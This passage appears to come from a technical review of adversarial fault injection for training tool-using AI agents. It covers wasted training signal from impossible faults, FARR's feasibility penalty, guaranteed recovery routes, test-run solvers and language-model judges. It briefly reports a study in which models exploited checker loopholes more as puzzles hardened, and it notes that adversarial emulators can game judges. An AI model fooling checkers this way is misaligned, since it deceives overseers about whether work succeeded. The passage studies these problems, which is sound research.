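For fault C, with *p* = 0.01 and *G* = 8, about 92% of groups contain only failures. These groups provide no training signal but take as much compute to run as any other. Nearly all of the remaining 8% contain one lucky guess, which gets an advantage of about +2.65, while the seven failures get −0.38 each. Training on these groups therefore makes the agent more likely to refund an amount it has made up.

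A group of failed runs gives zero signal only in methods that compare runs within the group. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) scores runs against a fixed reference, so a group of failures still pushes the agent away from what it tried. This raised accuracy from 28.4% to 73.8% on school mathematics problems with four runs per group, but those problems have solutions. The paper shows that the update from failed groups follows the gradient of (1 − *p*)ᴳ, the probability that all *G* runs fail when each succeeds with probability *p*. On a truly impossible fault, *p* is zero for every policy, so this quantity is always 1, its gradient is zero, and the method adds only noise.

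A developer could put up with wasted runs, but the small penalty that many training set-ups apply to each call, to discourage rambling, makes things worse. Suppose a successful refund earns 1 and each call, including the call to `escalate`, loses 0.02. Under fault C, seven runs try six lookups before they escalate, and each scores −0.14. The eighth tries one lookup, escalates at once and scores −0.04. Group-relative training divides by the standard deviation, so the size of the gap doesn't matter. The run that gave up early gets an advantage of +2.65, as much as a lone success would get in a group of failures.

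How far this spreads depends on the mix of faults. When `get_order` first times out, the agent cannot tell A from C. Escalating immediately costs a further 0.02. If the fault is A, a retry and a refund bring in 0.96. If it is C, five more lookups and an escalation cost 0.12. With a share *q* of such timeouts coming from C, persistence pays as long as

0.96(1 − *q*) − 0.12*q* > −0.02,

which holds until *q* reaches about 91%. A random injector would never come near that. An emulator that earns 0.99 for C and 0.02 for A may well pass it.

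A third objection is that developers can mix in clean tasks, as Chen and colleagues did. Clean runs keep successes in the training data and stop the agent from escalating before it has tried anything. But they contain no timeouts, so they don't enter the calculation above. An agent could do every clean task perfectly and still give up at the first error message. Training on recoverable faults would prevent that, but adding clean runs doesn't make the emulator write them.

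Giving up is also hard to unlearn. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on solvable mazes, where the agent could earn a reward of 1 for reaching the goal or a smaller reward for walking to a safe square that was easier to reach. With a reward of 0.4 for the safe square, standard training produced an agent that went there every time within a few updates. The same happened at every value they tried from 0.3 up. They attribute this to the size of the updates, which shrink as a policy becomes nearly certain of one outcome. If this happens with solvable mazes and a modest reward for giving up, it should happen faster when an adversary makes the tasks unsolvable, though nobody seems to have tested this with tools.

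An impossible task may also reward cheating, because nothing else can pass the checker. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted loopholes in three puzzle games and raised the difficulty in five steps. Most models used the loopholes more often as the puzzles became harder. The models were not in training, but in training a run that fooled the checker would be the only success in its group, so it would get the same large advantage as a lucky guess.

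### Lava World and the feasibility penalty

*Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) gives the clearest demonstration of the whole argument. It also offers a remedy, a method called FARR, which is motivated by the difficulty of setting limits on the adversary. If a developer sets the limits too tightly, the agent never meets conditions that it will face in use. If the limits are too loose, the adversary picks hopeless conditions and the agent becomes timid. In a complicated simulator, nobody can write down the right limits by hand.

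FARR lets the adversary choose anything but makes hopeless choices expensive. Let *θ* be a setting of the environment, *U*(*π*, *θ*) the expected return of policy *π* there, and BR(*θ*) a best response, meaning a policy that does as well as possible in that setting. The setting is feasible if

*U*(BR(*θ*), *θ*) ≥ *λ*,

where *λ* is the lowest return that a well-adapted agent should be able to get in practice. The adversary tries to minimise

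*U*^*λ*(*π*, *θ*) = *C* if *θ* is infeasible, and *U*(*π*, *θ*) otherwise.

Here *C* is a large positive number. If *C* exceeds every return the agent could get, an infeasible setting is worse for the adversary than every feasible one, whatever the agent does, so the adversary never uses it at equilibrium. The result is the same as deleting the infeasible settings beforehand, provided that at least one feasible setting exists and the feasibility labels are right.

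A small game shows the effect. The adversary hides a bowl in a left cabinet, a middle cabinet that is harder to reach, or a right cabinet that is locked. The agent can't see the bowl and must decide whether to try to get it. As illustrative payoffs, suppose the agent gets 2 for succeeding on the left, 1 for succeeding in the middle, −1 for failing, and 0 for not trying. In the original game, the adversary uses the locked cabinet, so the agent would lose 1 by trying and doesn't try. Lanier and colleagues show that the agent never tries in any equilibrium. They then set *λ* = 1 and *C* = 500. No policy can earn 1 from the locked cabinet, so the adversary now loses 500 if it chooses that cabinet. It moves the bowl to the middle, and the agent's best response is always to try.

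Lava World applies the same idea with learning agents. The agent starts on a small platform surrounded by lava, on a five-by-five grid. The adversary can hide the goal in any cell, including lava, except the starting one. Each step that doesn't reach the goal gives a reward of −1, for up to 20 steps. Stepping into lava ends the run with a reward of −15, even if the goal is there. With *λ* = −10, the feasible goals are exactly those on the platform.

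The minimax adversary learned to put the goal in the lava every time. Against that adversary, an agent that searches the platform loses 20 and one that jumps into the lava loses 15, so the agent learned to jump at once. The refund agent escalates immediately for the same reason, since ending the run is the best policy when nothing can succeed and every step is penalised. Placing goals at random did no better, because most cells are lava. Random fault injection could fail the same way if most of the injected faults are hopeless. An adversary rewarded for regret, which the maze-building method PAIRED introduced to avoid unsolvable tasks, put most goals on the platform but some in the lava. FARR, with *C* = 50, eventually put every goal on the platform, and its agent had the best worst-case return over feasible goals.

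Lanier and colleagues repeated the comparison with three simulated robots that had to keep moving while sideways forces pushed them. The adversary set the distribution of the forces, and some distributions made progress almost impossible. The researchers tested each robot with three values of the threshold *λ*. The minimax adversary consistently chose the most extreme forces, which were infeasible, and agents trained against it failed to learn. FARR's adversary mixed moderate forces with ones an agent could barely withstand, and agents trained against it did well at all the thresholds. Training with random forces or regret worked as well at some thresholds but left exploitable weaknesses at others.

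FARR takes a lot of computation because it has to train a separate best response for every setting the adversary considers. Each round added three settings and one new policy for the agent, so three of every four training runs went into measuring feasibility. For the robots, each of those runs took six or seven million steps, and an experiment took about 72 hours, even though the networks were tiny. Training a language model afresh for every candidate fault would take far too much computation.

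In FARR, the software drew new settings at random, rather than training the adversary to write them, and then calculated how often to use each. This was practical because the robots' forces had only two parameters. The experiments therefore confirm that a failure reward favours impossible settings when they are available, but they don't test how readily a trained language model would invent impossible tool faults.

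The other limit is that a best response trained on a single setting can memorise it, which can make an impossible fault count as feasible. In Lava World it walks straight to the hidden goal. In the refund example it would learn to pay $80 every time, so even fault E would count as feasible. Varying the prices of the orders it trains on would prevent this but require more training.

### When nobody knows which settings are feasible

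*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning* (Yu et al., 2026) addresses the same difficulty in safety problems, where the agent only has to avoid disaster. A car, for example, must not crash whatever the weather. A policy might score 0 in a setting where it stays safe and −1 where it does not, and be judged by its worst setting. If one setting is an ice storm at a speed that guarantees a skid, every policy's worst score is −1. A superb driver then scores the same as one that does nothing, so training has no way to favour the better policy. This differs from Lava World, where the agent was pushed towards a bad habit.

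The method of So and colleagues looks for the largest set of settings in which one policy can stay safe, and learns that policy at the same time. It relies on the fact that, in a simulator without randomness, one safe run proves that a setting is feasible, while a crash may only mean that the policy is still poor. The method keeps a list of settings proven feasible and trains a classifier on that list together with the latest runs. In theory, the ideal classifier never marks an infeasible setting as feasible.

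The method draws 88% of its training settings from those the classifier rejects, because any undiscovered feasible settings must be among them. Another 10% come from a store of proven settings on which the policy did badly, and the last 2% from the original distribution. The method stayed safe in over 50% more of the hardest settings than the best earlier method. Leaving out the exploration of rejected settings cut coverage substantially, and leaving out the store of hard cases made training unstable.

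One paper whose method outperformed FARR, among others, explains why FARR did worse. If an agent can only master a hard setting after practising on easier ones, a best response trained on that setting alone will fail, and FARR will label the setting infeasible. The comparison depends on the training budget, which was 50,000 steps for each best response, but any practical budget would have the same problem.

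Tool faults would break the asymmetry that the method of So and colleagues depends on. The method assumes that the dynamics are deterministic and that the policy can see the setting it faces. An agent under fault C can't see the setting, but about once in 100 runs it will guess the right price. The method would then list C as proven feasible and return to it whenever the agent did badly, which would be nearly always. With tools, a setting should count as proven feasible only after repeated success across different prices.

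### Minimax with environments that a language model writes

*COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) shows that a minimax adversary can work with a language model if something else guarantees that the environments can be solved. GPT-5.2 writes both the environments and the policies as Python programs, for mazes with locked doors, navigation among obstacles, and driving in a simulated town. In each round the model proposes several variations on the last environment, and the software keeps the one where the current mixture of policies does worst. The model then writes a new policy for that environment, and the software recalculates the mixture to give the best worst-case result over all the environments so far.

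They acknowledge that environments written without constraints can be infeasible, and they limit this differently in each domain:

- **Mazes.** The generated code must call fixed functions that search for a path and check that the agent can get the keys it needs. It may retry a layout up to 1,000 times, and the model may not alter the functions.
- **Obstacles.** A reachability check enlarges every obstacle by the agent's radius and confirms that a route to the goal remains.
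- **Driving.** The prompt bans buses, trucks and anything else that might block the road, and allows one structural change at a time. Nothing comparable to a path search proves that a safe drive exists.

With these limits, the environments became harder but remained solvable. GPT-5.2 consistently failed when it tried to write a policy directly for the hardest environment in each domain, but policies developed through the easier environments had some success. Such a task would wrongly appear impossible if a solver started from scratch, as So and colleagues describe.

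*COvolve* puts less pressure on its limits than an adversarial emulator would, because GPT-5.2's weights stay fixed, so the model never learns from the failures it causes, and the only selection is among a handful of candidates per round. Sygkounas and colleagues did not run the system without the checks, so the results don't show how often it would have produced unsolvable environments. They leave regret, which might replace hand-written checks, to future work. For now, solvability is guaranteed by a path search, which requires a map. Mazes come with one, but a developer would have to supply one for an emulator that makes up each tool's reply as it goes.

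## Guaranteeing a way through, by design and by test run

A developer who has no map of a task can still keep its faults recoverable by writing limits into the software between the agent and its tools, so that the emulator cannot block every route to a solution, however much reward it would earn by doing so. Alternatively, the developer can let the emulator write any fault, then run a script or a strong model on the faulted task to see whether it can still be completed. Limits take almost no compute to enforce, but they rule out some useful faults. Test runs can accept any kind of fault, but they take a lot of compute and often reject hard faults that have a solution.

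### A budget for faults

*Bench2Robust*, the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, has an unusually explicit set of limits. Its software intercepts every tool call and follows these steps:

1. **Choose what to block.** Before the run, the software assigns one of three scenarios. In the *retry* scenario it blocks nothing, so the original route stays open. In the *switch* scenario it finds tools that can replace each other in this task and blocks one option, chosen at random, for the whole run. In the *no-route* scenario it blocks every route to the goal, and the agent should escalate.
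2. **Look for a block.** If the agent calls a blocked tool, the software returns an error. The call does not run and the database stays as it was.
3. **Check the limits.** For any other call, the software checks that it has inserted fewer than five random faults in this run, and that this tool has not just failed twice in a row. If the run has reached either limit, the call goes through normally.
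4. **Draw a fault.** If both limits allow a fault, the software draws at random. The call works with probability 0.6, and nine types of fault share the other 0.4.
5. **Apply the fault.** Six types are visible errors, such as a timeout, a rate limit or a refused login. For these the software returns an error message and does not run the call. The other three are silent: missing fields, outdated values, and numbers that are wrong by 10–25%. Here the tool runs normally and the software changes only the reply.

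Blocks do not count towards the limit of five. In the refund example, fault A (one timeout) belongs to the retry scenario, fault B (`get_order` down) to the switch scenario and fault C (both lookups down) to the no-route scenario.

With purely random faults, an agent that retries everything looks robust if a timeout happens to clear on the next call, while a sensible agent scores badly if the timeout happens to persist. The software avoids this by assigning each run a scenario, so the developer knows which response is correct. Mixing the scenarios also stops the agent from learning that retrying always works. No-route runs enter only in the last two of five training phases, at 10% and then 25% of runs, and the reward gives no credit for stopping correctly.

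### What the budget guarantees

For visible errors, a simple sum shows whether the agent has enough room. Suppose the agent needs *L* calls to finish by a route that is still open, including any call it wastes on discovering a block. Suppose also that the software can insert at most *B* further errors, each of which costs one call. The agent can always finish within *H* steps if

*H* ≥ *L* + *B*.

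When `get_order` is permanently down, the agent needs three calls: one to discover the outage, one to `list_orders` and one to pay. Five random errors raise that to at most eight, which is within the ten-step limit. That maximum is the same however the five errors are chosen, so it would also hold for an emulator trained to make the agent fail, although Chen and colleagues used only random faults.

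Silent faults are harder to contain. Suppose an adversarial emulator uses all five of its faults to report a price of $60 instead of $80. The agent can be certain of a price once it has seen it six times, because at most five replies are false. In the worst case, that takes eleven lookups, plus a twelfth call for the refund. Random faults are easier to detect because two wrong prices rarely match, but an emulator trained to mislead would repeat the same wrong price. To keep such a fault recoverable within ten steps, the developer has to reserve a source that the emulator cannot alter and that the agent has reason to trust, such as an itemised bill.

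The reward in *Bench2Robust* also discourages this kind of checking. It halves when the agent makes the same call three times and drops to zero at four. The limit guarantees that a third attempt will work after two timeouts, but an agent that makes that attempt loses half its reward. A developer who sets a limit on faults needs to check that the reward doesn't penalize the retries needed to get past them.

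Leaving the database unchanged keeps the checker's answer valid, which is one of the tests of fairness. But the rule that a call never runs when it returns a visible error also excludes fault G, where the refund goes through and the tool then reports a timeout. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this simplification. An agent can safely retry any payment that times out in their environment, so it could learn to do this and then pay real customers twice.

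A limit on the number of faults doesn't restrict their content either. An emulator that writes free text could stay within a budget of five faults and still use one to misstate the refund policy, which would be unfair.

### What agents learned under these limits

Faults lowered success in 69 of the benchmark's 70 pairings of model and task group, by up to 46.7 percentage points. Chen and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B on 937 retail tasks and tested it on 402 others. They also wrote recovery notes that the agent could read during a run. The notes listed which tools could replace which, and included rules such as "retry at least once" and estimates of how often runs had recovered from each error on each tool. The agent always had the notes during training, and they tested it both with and without them.

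| Qwen3-4B on held-out retail tasks | No faults | Faults | Faults, with five extra tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 64.3% | 20.1% | 31.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 64.5% | 26.4% | 38.8% |
| Notes only | 65.3% | 36.9% | 43.6% |
| Reinforcement learning and notes | 63.9% | 40.8% | 45.5% |

Without the notes, training raised success under faults by 6.3 points and did not lower success on tasks without faults. The notes helped far more than training did. Adding five tools that reached the same data in another way also helped far more, raising the untrained agent's success by nearly 12 points. Extra routes can therefore help even an agent that hasn't practiced looking for them.

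The notes were most useful when the agent could see that something had gone wrong. They raised success by 18 to 25 points under timeouts, rate limits, server errors and garbled replies. When tools returned wrong values, the notes lowered success from 33.8% to 29.2%, and training raised it to 39.8%.

Chen and colleagues also varied the limits. With at most three random faults and never two in a row on one tool, the trained agent with notes succeeded on 52.2% of tasks, compared with 43.8% under the usual limits. The untrained agent improved only slightly, from 21.6% to 23.9%. Loosening the limits to seven faults, with up to three in a row, made little difference to either agent. These figures come from a single random seed.

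The experiment does not show how much the scenarios themselves contributed. Each trained model comes from a single training run, and no comparison tests this design against the same number of faults placed without a guaranteed route. The results show that agents can learn some recovery under such limits, but not that the limits caused it.

### Faults that follow the agent

*Bench2Robust* chooses the blocked tool before the run starts, so an agent may take another route and never encounter the block. ToolMaze, a benchmark by Zhu and colleagues that lists every valid route in advance, avoids this by assigning the fault to a group of interchangeable tools. The fault affects whichever tool in the group the agent calls first, and the software then protects the others from it.

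In the refund shop, whichever of `get_order` and `list_orders` an agent called first would be broken, and the other would work. Every agent therefore meets a fault and has a way round it. In the most complex tasks the rule applies to each branch separately, so a run can contain several faults, but every branch still has a working route. Tasks with only one route are the exception, because a permanent fault there leaves the agent with no alternative.

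To guarantee a way through, Zhu and colleagues built 270 simulated tools by hand and sorted them into 126 groups of alternatives. A program then listed the valid routes for each task, two at the middle levels of complexity and six at the highest. The researchers also set the faulty replies in advance, so every model receives the same ones.

A task can still be hard when a route is guaranteed. The best result under permanent visible errors came from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which completed 46.75% of tasks when warned that tools might fail. It completed about 70% when all tools worked.

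ToolMaze tests agents rather than training them, and its rule would need some variation if it were used for training. If the second tool in a group always works, an agent can learn to trust it without checking. That habit would fail in any outage that affects both tools.

### Leaving the question intact

In a reasoning task, the designer can guarantee a way through by preventing the adversary from changing the question. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* introduces GASP, a method in which one model plays both the agent and an adversary that corrupts part of the agent's reasoning.

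Training uses only mathematics problems that the starting model solved in all four attempts. The software cuts a correct solution at the beginning or after 25%, 50% or 75%, and gives roughly the next tenth to the adversary, which rewrites it to contain an error. The agent continues from the corrupted text and gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct, while the adversary gets 1 if the answer is wrong.

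The adversary's instructions are to change existing numbers, keep the style and avoid stating a final answer, but its reward does not enforce any of this. The software provides the guarantee by letting the adversary write only a short passage. The question still contains every fact the agent needs, so the agent can discard the bad step and work out the answer again. The four-out-of-four filter is evidence that it can, because a model that solves a problem half the time would pass only about 6% of the time.

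The researchers tested Qwen3-8B on school mathematics problems that it could reliably solve, with reasoning that GPT-5 had corrupted. Training raised its accuracy on these problems from 14.7% to 98.7%. On uncorrupted problems, accuracy rose from 84.9% to 93.7%.

Adversarial training accounts for only part of this. GASP also shows the model the correct and corrupted passages side by side, asks it for a short repair, and trains it to produce that repair when it sees only the corrupted passage. Without this exercise, accuracy on corrupted problems reached 44.4%. The exercise addresses the shortage of successful recoveries early in training. If each attempt has a 1% chance of recovering, a GASP group of 64 attempts has a 53% chance of containing no success.

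How much it helps to train the adversary depends on the alternative. On a wider test that included problems the model could not reliably solve, the full method reached 85.7%, compared with 40.2% when the adversary did not learn. But prompting GPT-5 to write the corruptions during training, with no reward for making the agent fail, worked almost as well as the full method, reaching 83%.

This guarantee is less simple for tool tasks because the request may not contain every fact the agent needs. The customer's request does not mention the price, so an agent that rejects a false reply of $60 still needs a way to get the true price. The equivalent rule for an emulator would be to leave at least one usable source for every fact the task depends on.

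### Replaying a known solution

The easiest test run replays an existing solution. Prime Intellect's *General Agent* (2026) is a collection of 4,504 tool tasks that a language model wrote for training agents. For each task, the model supplies a database, the tools, the request, a checker and a list of calls that solves the task. For a simple spa booking, the three calls look up the services, look up the therapists and book a therapist.

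The software first runs the checker on the untouched database. This check must fail, which shows that the task is not already complete. The software then replays the list and runs the checker again. This time the check must pass, which shows that at least one solution works with the tools and database and satisfies the checker.

Replay works well for a task without faults, but when there are faults it can wrongly fail or wrongly pass the task. Suppose the recorded solution to the refund task is to call `get_order` and then `issue_refund` for $80. If the payment tool times out once before paying, a single retry would fix it. The recorded solution contains no retry, so the replay fails and the developer discards a recoverable fault.

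The replay passes under fault E, where both lookups show $60, because the list already contains $80 and the lookup results don't affect it. The replay passes under fault C for the same reason, even though no agent could find the true price under either fault.

A better script would read the price from the tools' replies, retry a failed lookup, try the other lookup, and check whether a refund went through before paying again. Such a script gets through A, B and G and fails under C and E, as it should. But it can recover only in ways its author thought of.

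A strong model can find others if it works under the same conditions as the agent. It can solve fault D if the developer tells it which lookup is wrong, even when the agent could not tell the two prices apart, and it can solve E if given the true price. Such hints can help measure how far an agent falls short of the best possible result, but success with them does not show that a task is solvable, because the definition allows a policy only the information that the agent has.

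### What a success or a failure proves

A solver's failure is weaker evidence than its success, and how much weaker depends on the number of runs. If a solver succeeds under a fault with probability *p*, and its runs are independent, the chance of no success in *n* runs is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Solver's success rate | No success in 8 runs | No success in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 82% |
| 5% | 66% | 36% |
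| 10% | 43% | 12% |
| 25% | 10% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 0.4% | about 0% |

A fault that the solver survives 10% of the time therefore looks impossible in 43% of eight-run tests. Bringing that error rate below 5% would take 29 runs per test, or 299 if the solver survives the fault only 1% of the time.

A success in test runs can be much stronger evidence that a fault is solvable than repeated failures are that it is impossible. Suppose half of all candidate faults are solvable, and the solver succeeds on these in 10% of runs. The other half are impossible, but a lucky guess passes in 1% of runs. If at least one of eight runs succeeds, the probability that the fault is solvable rises from 50% to 88%. If all eight fail, it falls only to 32%.

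Lucky guesses become more of a problem when the emulator proposes many impossible faults. Of 1,000 faults like E, about 77 would produce at least one success in eight runs. Requiring two successes would reduce that to about three, but it would also reject 81% of the faults the solver survives 10% of the time, up from 43%. It is often better to make guessing harder, for example by using prices with dollars and cents and changing them between runs.

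All these calculations depend on which model is used as the solver. Prime Intellect ran GPT-5-mini 20 times on each task and accepted the task only if the success rate fell within a target range. On the hardest of five levels, GPT-5-mini succeeded in 25% of runs on average, while the stronger GLM-5.1 succeeded in 79%. A developer who relied on the weaker model would call many more tasks impossible. The published target for the hardest level is 0% to 20%, so a task could qualify even if GPT-5-mini never solved it. The replay would then be the only evidence that the task can be solved.

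A stronger solver can still do worse on some tasks. On one version of the spa booking, GPT-5-mini succeeded 35% of the time and GLM-5.1 only 10%, so eight runs of GLM-5.1 would have a 43% chance of all failing. Some of its mistakes also look systematic. In a related version, the customer wanted a gentle massage, and in almost all its failed runs GLM-5.1 booked a type known for being gentle but listed in the database as medium pressure. Repeating a run does little about an error that the model makes for the same reason each time. Using two different models, or one model with different instructions, would give better evidence than the same number of runs from a single set-up.

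### Testing whole websites before training

The best evidence that such checks improve learning comes from simulated websites. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 500 sites of 15–30 pages each, covering shopping, banking, healthcare and three other domains. Every site had a database and a set of tasks with a program to check the result. All the tasks were supposed to be feasible, but only 48.6% were.

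One task, to order a wireless mouse for less than $30, was impossible to complete, although each page looked plausible. The product list gave the price as $24.99, but the product's own page gave it as $34.99. The "Add to cart" button changed the page without putting anything in the cart, and no button could set the order's status to "placed", which the checker required.

To test feasibility, a program tries every action available from the starting page, then from each resulting state, until it satisfies the checker or reaches the step limit. If it finds no route, language models and fixed rules look for the defect, and the software repairs the part of the site that caused it. After three rounds of repair, 90.7% of tasks were feasible, and the final figure was 94.8%.

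A repair process can learn to satisfy its own test, so Zhang and colleagues audited a sample of 720 tasks. A separately written search program classified 92.9% of them as feasible. The researchers also attempted 240 by hand and completed 91.7%. The original test had wrongly passed 2.3%.

They then used reinforcement learning to train a small web agent, with fewer than 10 million parameters. It succeeded 58.7% of the time on new simulated sites. When they repeated the process without the feasibility test, the share of feasible training tasks fell to 75.6% and the agent's success rate fell to 38.5%. Impossible tasks therefore harmed training even though they were a minority and no adversary had written them. In another experiment, the researchers put defects back into working sites. Defects that made tasks impossible were rarer than content errors, such as a badly formatted price, but they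 harmed learning more.

The benefit carried over to websites that other researchers had built. On WebShop, an online shopping benchmark, an agent trained on the unrepaired sites succeeded 29.6% of the time. An agent trained on repaired sites, with a reward only for finishing the task, succeeded 37.2% of the time. Adding a reward for partial progress raised this to 43.8%.

The method would need one change to work for tool faults, because its search accepts any winning sequence of actions, even one an agent couldn't know to choose. On a website, most of the facts an agent needs are on the pages. But in the refund shop, a search that tried every amount from $1 to $100 would eventually pay $80 under fault E and report the task as feasible.

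### Cost and lost variety

Checking and repairing each site took Zhang and colleagues about 18 minutes and 116,000 language-model tokens. They did this once, before training, and could then reuse the site for many runs. An adversarial emulator keeps changing its faults as the agent improves, so a developer would have to keep testing them throughout training.

A tester can save runs by stopping at the first success. With a limit of eight, the average number of runs is

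(1 − (1 − *p*)⁸) / *p*.

That is about two runs for a fault that the solver survives half the time, 5.7 for one it survives 10% of the time, and the full eight for one it never survives. Most of the runs therefore go to hopeless faults, which an emulator rewarded for the solver's failures tends to produce. Limits in the software can remove many of these faults before testing begins.

The agent's own runs can also test whether a fault is recoverable. If the agent succeeds in several of its eight attempts under a fault, running a separate solver adds little. The developer needs the solver mainly when the agent fails all eight, to decide whether the emulator should keep its reward.

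If the emulator is rewarded only when the solver succeeds at least once in eight runs, its average reward for fault E falls from 0.99 to about 0.08, which removes most of the incentive to write impossible faults. But this test also weakens the incentive to write difficult ones. A fault that the agent never survives and the solver survives 10% of the time would bring an average reward of 0.57. A fault that the agent survives 40% of the time and the solver always survives would bring 0.6. The easier fault would be rewarded more, even though the harder one may expose a weakness that the agent could learn to correct. A stronger solver or more runs would reduce this bias but take more compute.

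Limits also reduce variety, by excluding whole types of fault. *Bench2Robust* leaves out payments that succeed before a timeout, and ToolMaze never breaks all the interchangeable tools at once. Developers can put some of these faults back under narrower conditions. For instance, they could allow fault G whenever the software ensures that a working lookup shows whether the refund went through.

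## Language-model judges as filters and penalties

A test run can show that a faulted task has a solution, but not that the fault makes sense. Suppose a tool falsely reports that the shop now refunds only half the price. A solver that ignores the notice and refunds the full $80 passes the checker, so the fault passes the test run even though it rewards agents for disregarding the rules they read. A developer can catch such faults by asking another language model, the judge, whether each one meets stated criteria. Judging a fault once also takes far less compute than eight full runs by a solver. But judges make mistakes, and an adversarial emulator earns reward by finding them.

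### What a judge needs to see

In fault F, the tools report that order 1042 never existed, while the checker still requires an $80 refund. A solver fails nearly every run, but its failure rate alone can't distinguish this fault from a hard but solvable one. A judge that compares the tools' replies with the checker can find the contradiction. It can also catch problems that a strong solver works around, such as replies that contradict one another or an implausible set of simultaneous outages.

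For this the judge needs the goal, the true state of the emulated shop, the fault and the checker. It can't detect fault E without the true state, because both lookups return $60. Fault F looks like an ordinary request about a missing order unless the judge can see the checker. The judge also needs the agent's tools and rules to tell whether a permitted route remains.

A judge that is given the true state may call E solvable because it has the real price. It therefore has to be instructed to decide whether the agent could find out the price from its own tools.

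### AgentPerturb's four checks

Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, give an unusually complete specification of such a judge. Their benchmark alters one of four things that an agent reads: the user's request, the written procedure, the earlier conversation or the descriptions of the tools. It leaves the tools' replies alone, so it is a neighbour of fault injection and not an example of it. One language model writes the alteration, which removes needed information, adds irrelevant material or inserts an error. A separate model then applies four checks:

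1. **One target changed.** Only the declared part differs from the original. Any other change fails, however harmless it looks.
2. **Goal preserved.** The request and the expected answer stay the same. An alteration that makes a different answer correct fails.
3. **A successful path left.** At least one way to the expected result remains. If the alteration inserts an error, the agent must be able to detect or repair it during the run.
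4. **Executable.** The task still runs, and the scoring notes match the benchmark's own checker.

The judge receives the original task, the proposed change, a label for what the change should affect, and the scoring notes. Its instructions forbid it to repair the task or rate its difficulty. Ordinary software validates formats and runs the benchmark's tests if it has any. If a proposed change fails any check, the system discards it and writes another.

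The third check would reject E and F, since the agent can't detect the error in either. But none of the four checks covers consistency between replies, which matters more for an emulator that makes up its replies as it goes.

When an alteration in AgentPerturb removes something the agent can't finish without, the right answer stays the same and the agent has to ask a simulated user for the missing piece. One task asks how much value an acquisition adds. The answer is (17.1 − 4.5) × 466, or $5,871.6 million, where 17.1 is the buyer's own valuation multiple, 4.5 is the multiple it pays and 466 is the target's earnings in millions. The alteration deleted the 17.1 from notes of an earlier conversation. In the run that Xu and colleagues describe, the agent neither asked for the figure nor looked it up in the slides it had, and reported 4.5 × 466, or $2,097 million. Fault C would become recoverable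 in the same way if the agent could ask the customer, who could read $80 off the receipt. The checker would not have to change.

On average, ten models lost 21.8% of their score on one set of tasks and 26.4% on another. Those losses don't show that the judge worked, because any unsolvable task it failed to reject would lower scores too. The judge's job was also easy, since the model that wrote the alterations got no reward when agents failed, so the judge only had to catch unintentional errors.

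### Reject, discard or penalise

Rejecting a fault before the run avoids wasting the agent's attempts on it. *Search Self-play* (2025), which rewards a question writer when a search agent fails, filters questions in advance with fixed rules and then a check against retrieved documents. Filtering in advance is harder with a live emulator, because it writes each reply only when the agent makes a call. The developer can have the judge read every reply, which adds a model call each time, or have the emulator commit to a plan such as "`get_order` is down for the whole run" and enforce it with software.

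A judge can reduce a task's reward instead of rejecting the task. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes a common scheme that rewards task writers for the solver's failures only if some attempts succeed. Some systems multiply this reward by a judge's score, so a doubtful task receives a smaller reward.

Discarding the run afterwards lets the judge read the whole transcript, including contradictions that developed along the way, but the compute has already been used. After reading eight failures, the judge may also wrongly attribute them to the fault instead of the agent's weakness, and so discard the hardest useful faults. Hiding the outcome from the judge would help. Unless a discarded run counts as zero reward, training won't discourage the emulator from writing similar faults.

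A penalty discourages a generator from producing invalid output. In *WIST* (2026), one model writes questions from web pages and also learns to answer them. Questions that fail a rule-based validator earn a negative reward, which is used to train the model's question writing, but the model is never given those questions to answer.

In group-relative training, a large penalty for invalid faults can shrink the differences in advantage between valid ones. Suppose the emulator writes seven valid faults, under which the agent completes 20%, 30% and so on up to 80% of its subtasks, and each fault's reward is minus that share. The hardest fault gets an advantage of +1.5 and the easiest −1.5. Now add an eighth fault, which the judge catches and which receives a reward of −5. The hardest valid fault then gets about +0.58 and the easiest +0.18, so training makes all seven more likely, with little preference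 for the harder ones. A smaller penalty, just below the worst valid score, would reduce this effect.

### StressSim

The clearest test of a validity penalty is in *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026). It presents StressSim, a simulated customer that tries to make an agent fail without changing the customer's goal. One model call tracks which parts of the goal are done, another plans the next move, and a third writes the message. Only the planner's instructions change during the search. For each task, a language model rewrites the best instructions so far based on how they performed, and the software keeps the highest-scoring versions. The search uses 20 conversations per task.

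A conversation is valid only if it meets two conditions, which language-model judges assess:

- **Information.** The user states or confirms every fact the agent needs before the agent supplies it.
- **Behaviour.** The user sounds natural, doesn't contradict earlier statements, doesn't block progress, doesn't repeat things excessively and really pursues the goal.

The score to maximise is

*R* = −(share of subtasks completed) − *β*(1 − *C*),

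where *C* is 1 for a valid conversation and 0 for an invalid one, and *β* is 5. Since the share lies between 0 and 1, a conversation that the judge calls invalid always scores below one that it calls valid.

Sharma and colleagues tested three agents on 50 tasks each from MultiWOZ, a set of travel and restaurant bookings, and from the retail and airline parts of τ-bench. They discarded invalid conversations and tried again, up to 15 times, until they had five valid ones per task. On retail tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded in 58.8% of conversations with a standard simulated user and 38.4% with StressSim. Its estimated chance of succeeding in all four of four attempts fell from 32% to 10%. Kimi-K2.6's success rate fell from 55.2% to 27.2%, and its estimated chance of succeeding in all four attempts fell from 32% to zero. GPT-5.4-nano's success rate on airline tasks was already low and did not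 fall, going from 9.6% to 10.4%.

The judge passed between 90% and 100% of StressSim's first conversations. Each agent also had an estimated 98% chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts at a MultiWOZ task, which is better evidence than the judge's verdicts that these tasks remained solvable.

The comparison with a hand-written difficult user, who asks for unavailable services, shows why the score has to include validity. The table gives success per conversation on MultiWOZ and, in brackets, the share of first conversations that the judge called valid.

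| Agent | Standard user | StressSim | Unavailable-service user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 80.0% (92%) | 63.6% (96%) | 41.6% (80%) |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 92.4% (94%) | 78.4% (94%) | 60.4% (84%) |
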